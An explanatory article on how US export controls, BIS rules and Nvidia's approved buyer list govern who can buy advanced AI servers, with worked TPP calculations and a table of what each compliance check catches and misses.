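# How Nvidia and its server makers control who can buy advanced AI servers

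## Why does a seller of AI servers have to know who the buyer is?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and of computers that contain them, to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most of the chips come from Nvidia and reach customers inside servers that other companies build and sell. Whether a sale is legal depends largely on who will use the server and where, so Nvidia and its server makers check their buyers before and after a sale.

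The stated reason for the controls is mainly military. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes Chinese use of such chips in military planning and logistics, autonomous military systems, and the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS later extended the controls beyond China because Chinese buyers were trying to get the chips through other countries and to use them in data centres abroad.

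### The server and the companies that handle it

An AI server is a computer for training or running AI models, usually sold as one unit with eight or more AI chips inside. Nvidia designs the chips and has most of them made in Taiwan. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and ASUS build them into complete machines. Large customers may buy directly from the server maker, while smaller ones often buy through a local reseller or a distributor, which supplies many sellers.

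The buyer is often a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that buys AI servers mainly to rent out their computing power. The end user is the organisation that will operate the server. A neocloud that runs its own servers is therefore the end user, even though its customers, who may be in another country, do most of the computing on them.

Each company in this chain knows its immediate customer best. Nvidia knows the server maker well, but may know the end user only through what a reseller told the server maker. Shippers, banks and forwarding agents also handle the goods or the paperwork. Every handover is a chance for diversion, which means moving a server to a place or user that the licence rules or the sale terms forbid.

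### When a sale needs a licence

A licence is permission from BIS for a particular export or other regulated activity. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which allow a company to ship without applying for a licence if it meets stated conditions. BIS's *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, defines the two separately, so a company that ships under an exception does not hold a licence.

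Three kinds of event can require a licence. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country. For example, a data centre in Kuala Lumpur makes a transfer if it sells its servers to another company in the same building, even if the servers stay where they are. BIS treats goods that pass through one country on the way to another as an export to their final destination.

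Under the foreign direct product rule, American export controls cover even a server that was assembled in Taiwan and never entered the United States. A foreign-made chip or server falls under the EAR if its type is on the control list and it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also falls under the EAR if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip plants depend on American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers Nvidia's chips wherever they are made. Shipping a server from Taiwan to Japan therefore counts as a reexport, and a Taiwanese server maker has much the same duties as one in Texas.

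The oldest test is where the servers are going. The EAR sort countries into groups, and advanced AI chips need a licence for most of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and much of Central Asia and the Middle East. The most important group here is D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and which the rules usually name together with Macau. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. Sales in those five countries to companies with an American parent are exempt from the new requirement if the seller reports them.

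A licence application is not always hopeless. In January, BIS (2026) opened a case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. Applicants have to list remote users who are in China and several other countries, or whose ultimate parent is there. (The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership.)

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS controls only some chips, which it identifies mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Chips do shorter operations faster, so without multiplying by bit length, a maker's choice of number format would change the score.

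The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022 and has since followed with faster chips, makes a convenient example. It does about 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800. Counting 8-bit operations gives the same answer, since the chip does twice as many of them on numbers half as long. The H100's specifications also list a 16-bit figure of about 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes a feature called sparsity, and TPP uses the figure without it. By Nvidia's account, sparsity doubles the standard performance of the chip's main arithmetic units by exploiting a regular pattern of zeros in a network's numbers.

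BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 of the control list, whose technical notes define TPP. It set the main threshold at 4,800, and the TPP of one H100 is more than three times that.

For a server with eight of them, the values add up:

8 × 15,830 ≈ 126,600

The servers' combined TPP matters when regulators look at a whole data centre. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for instance, has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 95 such servers. But the licence requirement for sales applies even to a single server, because computers that contain controlled chips have their own entries on the control list.

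### Names on a list

Sellers need a licence to supply some buyers, wherever those buyers are. BIS keeps the Entity List of companies, institutes and people it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. In most cases a seller needs a licence to supply anyone on it with any item under the EAR, including goods that aren't on the control list. The Treasury and the State Department keep their own lists, and the government publishes a combined version, the Consolidated Screening List, which sellers can search by name.

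Screening buyers against these lists is cheap, and every serious seller does it, but a listed company can evade it by continuing its business under a new name. BIS therefore tells sellers to be wary when a new customer shares senior managers with a listed company, has an address close to a listed party's, or wants a product that the seller once designed for a customer now on the list.

In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of the gap by extending Entity List controls to companies at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. According to the Federal Register (2025), BIS suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

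### What a seller is taken to know

A seller can still violate these rules if it doesn't ask who the buyer is. The EAR prohibit anyone from going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement traces this wording in the EAR to 1996, and American anti-bribery law has applied the same idea since 1988 to companies that pay bribes through agents.

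BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the agency's know-your-customer guidance, gives sellers a procedure for applying the definition. The seller first looks for red flags, meaning anything abnormal that suggests the goods are bound for a forbidden user, use or place. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who offers cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance, a customer who turns down routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination.

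A seller who sees a red flag must inquire, then reassess all the information, including the answers. The sale can go ahead if the explanation holds up. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually as a licence application. A seller who ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense, whatever its managers believed.

BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to keep customers from mentioning where the goods will end up. Such a policy gives a company no protection, and BIS usually treats it as an aggravating factor. A company also cannot defend itself by saying that senior managers were never told of a warning, because what one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge.

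The duty continues after delivery. A request to install, repair or upgrade a server can also raise a red flag if the seller has reason to think the server got where it is without a required licence.

However, a seller has no general duty to verify what a customer says if there are no red flags. It can take the customer's statements as true and repeat them in its own export papers. This makes sense for most trade, since nobody expects a pump maker to investigate every factory that buys a pump, but it is a weakness for AI servers. A well-prepared buyer with a plausible website, a registered office and a line of business that fits the order may raise no red flags, and the seller does nothing wrong by believing it. The rule also discourages sellers from investigating customers, because the more a company finds out, the more warning signs it will have to resolve. A competitor that collects only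 what arrives in the normal course of business has fewer to deal with. The ban on self-blinding is much less effective against a company that never looks for information than against one that shuts it out.

BIS responded in May 2025 with guidance that added eleven red flags for sellers of AI chips to watch for. Several concern whether the servers could physically run at the site, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or floor space. Others concern the customer, who may have little or no online presence, an unknown installation address, or a headquarters that the seller cannot locate.

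The first flag on that list is a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. A company set up to get around the controls would have no earlier history of buying, but neither would many honest neoclouds, which exist because demand for AI computing took off at about the same time. The flag does not block a sale, but it means a young company has more to explain than an old one and probably waits longer.

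### From where the server goes to who owns the buyer

Suppose a Tokyo-registered company owned by a firm in Shenzhen orders fifty AI servers for a data centre in Osaka. Japan is a close American ally, so a seller who looked only at the shipping address would see no need for a licence.

Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell advanced chips and servers to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A seller can therefore no longer rely on the location of the company placing the order, and has to trace its ownership to the ultimate parent.

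In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide licensing of advanced chips. The rule moved the ownership requirement for the most powerful chips from its old place in the EAR to the new worldwide licensing provisions. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster describes the law in the period that followed as unclear, and companies asked BIS whether the ownership requirement still applied.

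BIS replied on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said the ownership requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. Because the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, BIS reasoned, the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered sales to companies with a parent in China or Macau. Genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR could keep running and servicing the equipment they already had "until further notice".

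Two weeks later, BIS responded to sellers who had asked whether the guidance covered only the chips. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered computers containing them, so it applied to server makers.

Beijing criticised the guidance. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that lawyers saw it more as a clarification than as a new curb. The text of the EAR seems to support them, since it had contained the requirement for two and a half years. BIS had also hinted strongly at the requirement in its guidance of May 2025, which counted a hidden ultimate parent as a red flag and advised sellers to examine who owned a new customer. That guidance came out in the same month as the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Sellers who followed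 the advice had little to change in June 2026, but those who had read the promise as permission to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had a much bigger problem. In the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, BIS described the ownership requirement as current law.

A buyer's ownership is harder to check than its location. The order form gives an address, but a parent company may own the buyer through several holding companies in places that publish little about shareholders. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advises exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate. Honest buyers also have to disclose more information and spend more time on the purchase as a result.

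### Where the law stops and the seller's own policy begins

The law requires a seller of AI servers to get a licence when the destination, the buyer's name or the buyer's ownership calls for one. The seller must also resolve any red flags before shipping, and must not go ahead if it knows, as the EAR broadly defines knowledge, that a violation is about to occur. A seller that fails to meet these requirements can face civil or criminal penalties. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against American security interests, even if the company has broken no rule. A server maker in Asia could then lose its supply of Nvidia chips.

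Much of what a buyer goes through is recommended rather than required. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS suggested that sellers collect a signed certification of who will use the servers and for what, a written assurance from the data centre that it can run them, and a copy of a new customer's business licence. It called site visits a best practice and gave independent auditors as the alternative. BIS wrote that these suggestions were not meant to replace methods a company already found effective.

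However, following BIS's advice can create a legal duty. Sellers don't have to ask customers to sign such a statement, but BIS noted that a refusal may itself be a red flag, so a seller that asks and is refused can then be legally required to inquire. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further. To comply with its new limits on rented computing power, chip exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

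Other checks are company policy. They include Nvidia's approved buyer list, which is its internal record of customers cleared to buy advanced chips, and sale terms that forbid a customer to resell even where the EAR would allow it. A buyer can meet every legal requirement and still fail one of these checks. Nvidia's approval is not a licence, and the server maker, the distributor and the reseller are each still responsible for their own sale. Nvidia's online tool for looking up the export classification of its products provides the information "as is" and states that the user is responsible for complying with the law.

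## What checks does an order pass through, from first inquiry to delivery?

A company that wants AI servers usually has to pass several reviews before anyone quotes it a price. Viperatech, a reseller of AI hardware, described the process in August 2026 for customers who expected a price first. *AI Compute Compliance in 2026* (Tamim, 2026) lists nine steps from first inquiry to delivery.

Neither Nvidia nor the large server makers appear to publish an equivalent account, so this sequence comes mainly from one reseller. Viperatech advertises help with the paperwork, so it has some reason to make the process sound demanding. However, several of the steps resemble what BIS recommended to sellers in May 2025, and news reports support the claim that Nvidia reviews individual buyers. Tamim adds that not every customer goes through every step. The requirements depend on the hardware, the destination,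 the size of the project and the server maker's policies.

### From inquiry to approval

The buyer first tells the reseller what it wants to run, how much performance it needs and how large the installation will be. It then submits compliance papers that identify the end user, the servers' purpose and destination, and any existing agreement with a data centre. Many buyers have no suitable building, so they rent space in someone else's under a colocation agreement. The landlord provides floor space, power and cooling, and the tenant owns the machines.

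The reseller then decides whether to take the request further. It is the company closest to the buyer, but it earns nothing from a customer it turns away.

The server maker decides next. Its staff check that the papers are complete and consistent, and can ask for more. A reviewer might notice, for example, that the installation address for sixty servers is a small office. But if the papers are consistent, a desk review gives little reason to doubt them.

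After that, in Tamim's account, Nvidia "may be made aware" of the request and may then hold a live video meeting with the end user to confirm the details of the deployment. The meeting isn't meant to test anyone's technical expertise, but a buyer that exists only on paper would need to produce someone who can talk convincingly about its data centre. The supplier sometimes joins the call too, and if it wants the sale, it may be tempted to help the buyer answer.

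For larger projects, the server maker may send its own field engineers to assess whether the building suits the planned cluster (a group of servers wired together to work as one). It does this particularly when the servers come from the United States, Canada or Europe.

Nvidia then decides whether to give the project an opportunity number, or O-number, which helps the companies involved coordinate their reviews. A shared number should also make it easier to notice when two resellers describe the same project differently, although Tamim does not mention that use. The buyer may have to supply diagrams of its planned network at this stage. An O-number does not by itself oblige the customer to buy from a particular supplier, and Tamim does not say whether an order can go ahead without one.

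The last review before the price takes place in the server maker's global trade compliance department. Depending on the size of the project, the buyer may have to show:

- proof of funding, such as financial statements, contracts or letters of intent
- deployment plans
- hosting or colocation agreements
- the names of any third parties taking part

Proof of funding helps show whether the buyer can pay and who is really supplying the money. If a company founded last year orders millions of dollars' worth of servers, the money probably comes from someone else. If it comes from a parent company in China, the ownership requirement applies. Honest start-ups also rely on outside money, so the reviewer has to work out whether the backer is a lender, a minority investor or the owner. The hosting agreement is evidence that a real facility has agreed to house the servers.

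Nvidia has its own global trade compliance team, so a large order may have to satisfy compliance staff at both Nvidia and the server maker. *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia's team would answer to a new committee set up after co-founder Jensen Huang resigned.

### Why the price comes after approval

Tamim gives mostly practical reasons. Prices, stock and delivery times change so often that a quotation given before the reviews could be wrong by the time they finish. Submitting complete paperwork at the start also avoids revisions to the order later.

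Sellers have other reasons to work in this order. A sales team that has already agreed a price and reserved the stock will want the deal to pass review, and may press the reviewers to accept a weak explanation. The seller can also drop a sale over an unresolved red flag much more easily before there is a contract.

The sequence of checks can create problems for an honest buyer. Its bank may want to know the price before committing any money, but the server maker wants to see the money before anyone quotes a price. The data centre may also want a deposit to hold space for servers that the buyer might never get. Letters of intent help because they let a lender state its plans without a final commitment, and Tamim says that resellers can sometimes give a rough budget figure early on. These problems mostly affect new neoclouds, since an established company with cash and its own building has neither.

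### Shipping, and Nvidia's power to stop it

Once the buyer accepts a quotation, the seller controls how the servers are shipped. Depending on the destination, an approved freight company may carry them, the reseller may use its own designated channel, or the server maker may ship them directly. This makes it harder for a buyer to choose a freight company that will help send the servers somewhere else.

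The US agency BIS can also stop a shipment at any stage under *Part 740*, which contains the rules on licence exceptions. If the goods are already on the way, it can order the carrier to return them or unload them at any port of call.

Other reports from 2026 suggest that Nvidia can decide whether an order goes ahead, although Tamim makes its role sound rather optional. In *Nvidia builds a white list*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Nvidia had more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips and had toughened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. A company that is not on the list may not get past its first inquiry.

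Then, in November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cited the Financial Times, Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Nvidia could therefore block servers that customers had already ordered from another company.

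### A Malaysian order for 64 servers

Suppose a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur, with Malaysian owners, wants 64 eight-chip H100 servers. It plans to put them in rented space at a data centre in Johor, in the south of the country. The order's total processing performance is:

64 × 8 × 15,830 ≈ 8.1 million TPP

The company would first submit its business registration and a chart of its owners up to the ultimate parent. It would describe the work it plans to run on the servers and sign an end-use statement. Because it is renting space, it would also need to provide the colocation agreement and probably a written assurance that the site can run the machines. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 64 of them need roughly 650 kilowatts before cooling. The second review would also require proof of funding and the names of any lender, broker or outside operator involved.

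The order could stop at almost any of these points. The company might not be on Nvidia's list of approved buyers. The server maker might find that the colocation agreement covers only 200 kilowatts, which would suggest that the company made a planning mistake or that most of the servers are going elsewhere. On the video call, the company's managers might give an installation date that the data centre cannot meet. Some of these problems have innocent explanations, and the company could correct its papers and continue with the order.

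The funding documents could show that a firm in Shenzhen owns the company through a holding company in Singapore. The sale would then need a licence, whatever the other papers show about Johor. If the Shenzhen firm is only a lender, the ownership rule does not apply, but a careful reviewer would still ask what the lender gets in return. A right to use the servers, for example, would matter under the newer rules on remote access.

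Even if the company passes all these reviews, the sale now needs a licence under BIS's November rule because the servers are going to Malaysia. If the company's ultimate parent were American, it would be exempt as long as the seller reported the sale. These reports are monthly and began in December, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter article (Gayed, 2026).

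The servers might have qualified for a 30-day grace period, but only if they had already been on their way, rather than waiting in a warehouse, when the rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster describes the grace period as conditional.

At the beginning of December 2026, the order would probably stop at the shipping stage, even if its paperwork was in order. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia now need export licences before they can receive Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), again citing the Financial Times, added that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. A neocloud waiting for its servers may be paying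 for empty space in Johor and unable to give its own customers a date.

### The yearly limit that no longer applies

Tamim also warned buyers about a yearly limit of 26.9 million TPP for each "ultimate consignee", which is about 212 eight-chip H100 servers. That limit is no longer in force. It was part of a licence exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP), which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed lists LPP among the exceptions BIS removed when it rescinded that rule in November 2026.

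The LPP exception would have exempted smaller orders from the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. It did not cap how much a company could buy, because a buyer that wanted more than 26.9 million TPP in a year could still have applied for a licence or used another exception. Since BIS never enforced the worldwide requirement, a seller shipping to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia had no practical need for the exception. But the text remained in the EAR until November 2026, which may be why a reseller was still quoting the 26.9 million figure that August.

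BIS tried to stop buyers from splitting a large purchase into small ones to qualify for the exception. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent that owned the hardware, so all the subsidiaries in a group shared one allowance. It also counted shipments from every seller together. If the Kuala Lumpur company had belonged to a group whose Thai subsidiary had already bought 150 of the same servers that year, its own 64 would have brought the group's total to 214, just over the limit.

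Before shipping, the seller had to obtain a signed certification that the buyer had not used up its allowance, then send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 25 servers, required advance notice to BIS. Sellers could not see each other's shipments, so they relied on the buyer's certification for the running total. Only BIS, which received the certifications from all the sellers, could add them up.

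LPP also excluded China, the other countries in group D:5, Macau, and companies with a parent in any of them. A Census Bureau notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, explained that the exception covered quantities well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced AI models. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or in-country transfers, so the buyer had to deal fairly directly with the exporter.

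The Kuala Lumpur company faces stricter controls than it would have under the Diffusion Rule, although Gayed describes the rule's repeal as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. The company now needs a licence for even a single server. Under the rule, its 64 servers would have used about 30 per cent of the LPP allowance and, if it had bought them directly, would have needed a certificate and advance notice but no licence.

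The 12 million TPP threshold in the November rule applies to the computing power a data centre supplies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau, not to the amount of hardware a company buys. The 64 servers alone are below the threshold, but data centres that share work over a network count together. If the company also had 31 such servers at a linked site, and all 95 served Chinese customers, it would be over the threshold.

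### What each check can catch

Almost all the steps in Tamim's sequence come before delivery, and most depend on documents the buyer supplies. These steps are more useful for detecting a buyer that does not exist, or a site that could not hold the servers, than for predicting how a real company with a suitable site will use them.

Malaysian authorities have little information with which to check on servers after delivery. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Johari Abdul Ghani, a government minister, said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who had the chips. The seller's file may therefore be the best record of where the servers went. Nvidia has also begun to track some servers after the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports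 that cloud providers in the region must join Nvidia's monitoring programme if they want official partner status.

Until recently, the law did not cover server rentals. BIS took the position in 2009, and confirmed it in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). An order could therefore pass every check even if the buyer openly planned to rent the servers to Chinese companies. McQue reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access.

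The table lists the main deception or error that each check can catch and what the check can miss. It includes checks that continue after delivery.

| Check | What it is meant to catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search of government lists | A listed company that orders in its own name | The same business under a new name |
| Nvidia's approved buyer list | A shell buyer, meaning a company with no real business behind it | A change of owner or plans after approval |
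| Tracing of ownership | A hidden owner in China or another restricted country | Control through a private agreement or a stand-in shareholder |
| End-use statement | A missing or contradictory end user, use or address | A false story that the buyer tells consistently |
| Video meeting with the end user | A shell buyer, or a reseller posing as the end user | A real company that is buying for somebody else |
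| Proof of funding | A shell buyer, or a hidden owner who is paying | The original source of money that came through several companies |
| Hosting or colocation agreement | A false address | Whether the servers stay at the site |
| Site check before the sale | A false address, or a building that cannot run the servers | Anything that happens after the engineers leave |
| Controlled shipping | Diversion on the way to the site | Diversion after delivery |
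| No-resale condition | Onward sale by a buyer that respects its contract or fears the penalty | A sale that nobody reports |
| Post-shipment verification, including Nvidia's monitoring programme | Removal after delivery | Servers outside the programme, and rental to a barred user if the check covers only location |
| Due diligence on cloud customers | Rental to a barred user | A customer that hides its parent or passes its access on to others |

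## Who gets on Nvidia's approved buyer list?

Nvidia has not published its approved buyer list, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from one newspaper report. On 13 July 2026 the Financial Times, citing three unnamed people, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of Asian companies that could still buy its AI chips. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report, in a summary carried by The Standard as *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. A day later, Constantin noted that Nvidia had not commented publicly on the list.

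### The July cut

The Financial Times reports that Nvidia spent several months examining its customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan more closely. It verified their contracts, interviewed end users and sent staff to their data centres. More than half of its previous customers failed the first review and were removed from the list, and neoclouds fared worst. Rejected customers can reapply after making changes. Constantin points out that these three countries have come up most often in chip-diversion cases over the past two years.

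The Financial Times did not say how many companies remain on the list. The Reuters summary refers to Asian customers in general but describes a review in three countries, so the "more than half" figure may or may not include buyers in India or South Korea. The figure is also a share of customers rather than of servers. If Nvidia dropped sixty neoclouds that each bought 50 servers a year and kept forty companies that each bought 1,000, it would lose 60 per cent of its customers but only about 7 per cent of its sales.

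Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington, and the Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing. In March, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two employees over an alleged scheme to move about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through a South-East Asian company. In May, Nvidia was still publicly putting the responsibility on the companies that sell its chips. "We insist our partners are compliant," said Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. With the new list, Nvidia itself decides which of its partners' customers may buy.

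A place on the list does not guarantee delivery. The November halt that The Straits Times reported also holds up deliveries to approved buyers in Singapore and Malaysia. The halt does not affect Japan, where most sales need no licence, so Nvidia's list may be the biggest obstacle for a Japanese-owned neocloud.

### What Nvidia has not disclosed

Nvidia has not disclosed the criteria for getting on the list, the names of the companies on it, or any procedure for appealing a refusal. Outsiders also do not know how long an approval lasts or whether the Commerce Department can remove a company.

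A company that reapplies asks Nvidia to judge a new set of facts. This differs from an appeal, which would review whether Nvidia's first decision was right. A company rejected because Nvidia misread its ownership chart has nothing to change before reapplying.

According to Tom's Hardware, the checks are meant to separate genuine businesses from shell companies set up to forward servers to China. The reported checks suggest that a buyer probably needs a data centre that Nvidia's staff can visit, contracts that Nvidia can confirm, and end users who can explain their work in an interview. Ownership probably counts too, since BIS confirmed in May that sales to companies with a Chinese parent need a licence. Constantin warns that an operator that has done nothing wrong could lose its place over a shareholder it can't easily explain, though this is a possibility rather than a reported case.

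Neoclouds are likely to struggle with such interviews because their customers decide much of what happens on their servers. A bank that buys servers to detect fraud can describe its whole plan, but a neocloud may have signed up customers for a third of its machines and hope to rent out the rest after delivery, so it can't tell Nvidia who will be using them in a year.

A detailed description of Nvidia's tests would help shell companies prepare for them, and a list of approved buyers would show Nvidia's rivals who its customers are. But neither reason for secrecy explains why Nvidia could not publish a list of the documents it requires, a deadline for its decisions, or a promise to explain them. Honest companies need these to correct their applications, and smugglers would learn little from them that they couldn't learn from a reseller's sales staff.

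### Why an approved list is harder for a shell company

The Entity List and the government's other restricted lists bar the companies on them from buying, whereas an approved list allows only the companies on it to buy. An unknown company with no record will pass a search of the restricted lists, but it stays off an approved list until it can show that it is a real business.

A restricted list works slowly against companies set up for smuggling, because officials have to discover a company, gather evidence and agree to list it, and the company can keep buying in the meantime. Constantin cites reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sell for around $1 million in China, close to double the American list price. At that price, a shell company that diverted twenty servers before it was listed would take in nearly $10 million more than their combined list price. Its owners would lose little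 by abandoning the name and registering another.

An approved list makes it more expensive to replace a company, because the new one isn't on the list. To get it approved, the owners need premises, contracts and plausible customers. They may manage that, but it takes much more time and money than registering a company, and it gives an investigator more people and documents to examine.

Restricted lists can also miss subsidiaries of listed companies. BIS's rule extending Entity List controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones was due to come back into force in November, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until 10 January 2027, so a subsidiary with a different name can still pass a name search. The gap is smaller for AI servers than for most goods because a separate licence requirement for companies with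 a Chinese parent covers many of the same subsidiaries. But a seller can identify these subsidiaries only by tracing their ownership, which a review for an approved list can require before the first sale.

An approved list can become outdated because it records what each company was like when Nvidia reviewed it. An honest neocloud may pass, then run short of money a year later and accept a new owner. Approval also becomes more valuable once most other companies in the region cannot buy, so more people will ask an approved company for servers. Nvidia would have to repeat its reviews to catch such changes, and it has not disclosed whether it does.

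### Honest companies that lose their place

The size of the July cut suggests that Nvidia removed many companies that were not fronts for smuggling. Suppose it had 200 customers in the region and 20 of them were fronts. If it removed 101, just over half, and caught every front, it would also have removed:

101 − 20 = 81 of the 180 real businesses, or 45 per cent

In that case, four out of five companies removed from the list would be real businesses. The numbers are invented, but the result would change only if front companies made up much more than a tenth of Nvidia's customers.

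Some of those removals would be correct. Some real businesses have a Chinese parent, and Nvidia can't supply them without a licence. Others may have lacked a document, which would explain why Nvidia lets them reapply. But removal is weak evidence that a company diverted anything, and customers or lenders who treat it as proof will sometimes punish a company for bad paperwork.

Constantin expects the cut to help sellers that can offer similar computing power without such checks, increasingly Chinese chipmakers. That seems doubtful for now because, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology executive told the Financial Times that all of China's domestic suppliers were sold out, which would leave them little to sell abroad. A neocloud's customers are more likely to rent from a larger cloud company that Nvidia has approved.

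Large companies have an advantage in any system that requires approval. A compliance department costs much the same whether a company buys ten servers or ten thousand, and an established company has years of accounts and completed data centres to show. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule would have this effect, shifting chips towards the big American cloud companies operating abroad. It also predicted that most of the largest neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, G42 and Nebius, would be unaffected, because they could expand in the least restricted countries and get licences elsewhere. BIS never enforced the licensing plan, so nobody could test the forecast.

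The November 2026 rule favours American companies more directly, through the exemption for American-owned buyers that Morrison Foerster describes. A Malaysian neocloud needs a licence for even one server, while an American company operating in Malaysia can order hundreds without one. BIS may well have more confidence in companies it can investigate at home. But the exemption depends on the parent company's nationality, so a Malaysian operator cannot qualify, however careful it is.

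### The government's own approved list

The US government had already set up an approved list for data centres almost two years before Constantin described Nvidia as keeping a private register for a government "that would rather not write the list itself".

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme on 2 October 2024, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). It extended an older programme for approved companies in China and India. Once BIS had approved a data centre, exporters could send it advanced chips and most other controlled equipment without a separate licence each time. The programme was open to data centres in any country where the chips needed a licence, except the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5. Malaysia and Singapore had little use for it at the time, because most sales there did not need a licence.

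Applicants had to disclose a great deal. BIS wanted a list of the data centre's current and potential customers, unless the law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented it, and an account of any dealings with companies on the government's restricted lists. The application also had to cover:

- physical security at each site and the rules for staff access
- cybersecurity, monitoring and the investigation of incidents
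- how much computing power each kind of use would require
- the network's design and service providers
- how the operator would keep banned technology and vendors out of its supply chain
- export-control training

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* also requires candidates to list every name they do business under, which makes it harder to hide past problems by changing names.

Once approved, an operator had to report twice a year what controlled equipment it held, when each item had arrived and who had received it, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer did with its share. It also had to let American officials inspect the site and its records. BIS could add conditions, such as barring access for anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List or limiting the computing power the operator supplied to countries of concern. The operator could move equipment within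 the country only to another of its own approved sites, and needed separate permission to send it abroad.

The programme also required approved operators to report any material change promptly, because BIS treated their applications as continuing statements of fact. An operator that failed to report a new controlling shareholder, for example, would be breaking the terms of its approval. Nvidia could put a similar duty in its contracts, but whether it has done so is not public.

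Applications went to the End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs. BIS lists the Departments of State, Defense and Energy as the other permanent members, with further agencies joining as needed. The committee considered the applicant's export record, its relationships with other companies, and the export controls of the country where the data centre stood. That country's government also had to give the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A large state-backed operator could probably arrange these assurances, but a neocloud with a few hundred servers would have trouble persuading its foreign ministry to help. BIS expected the rule to lead to only about ten licence applications.

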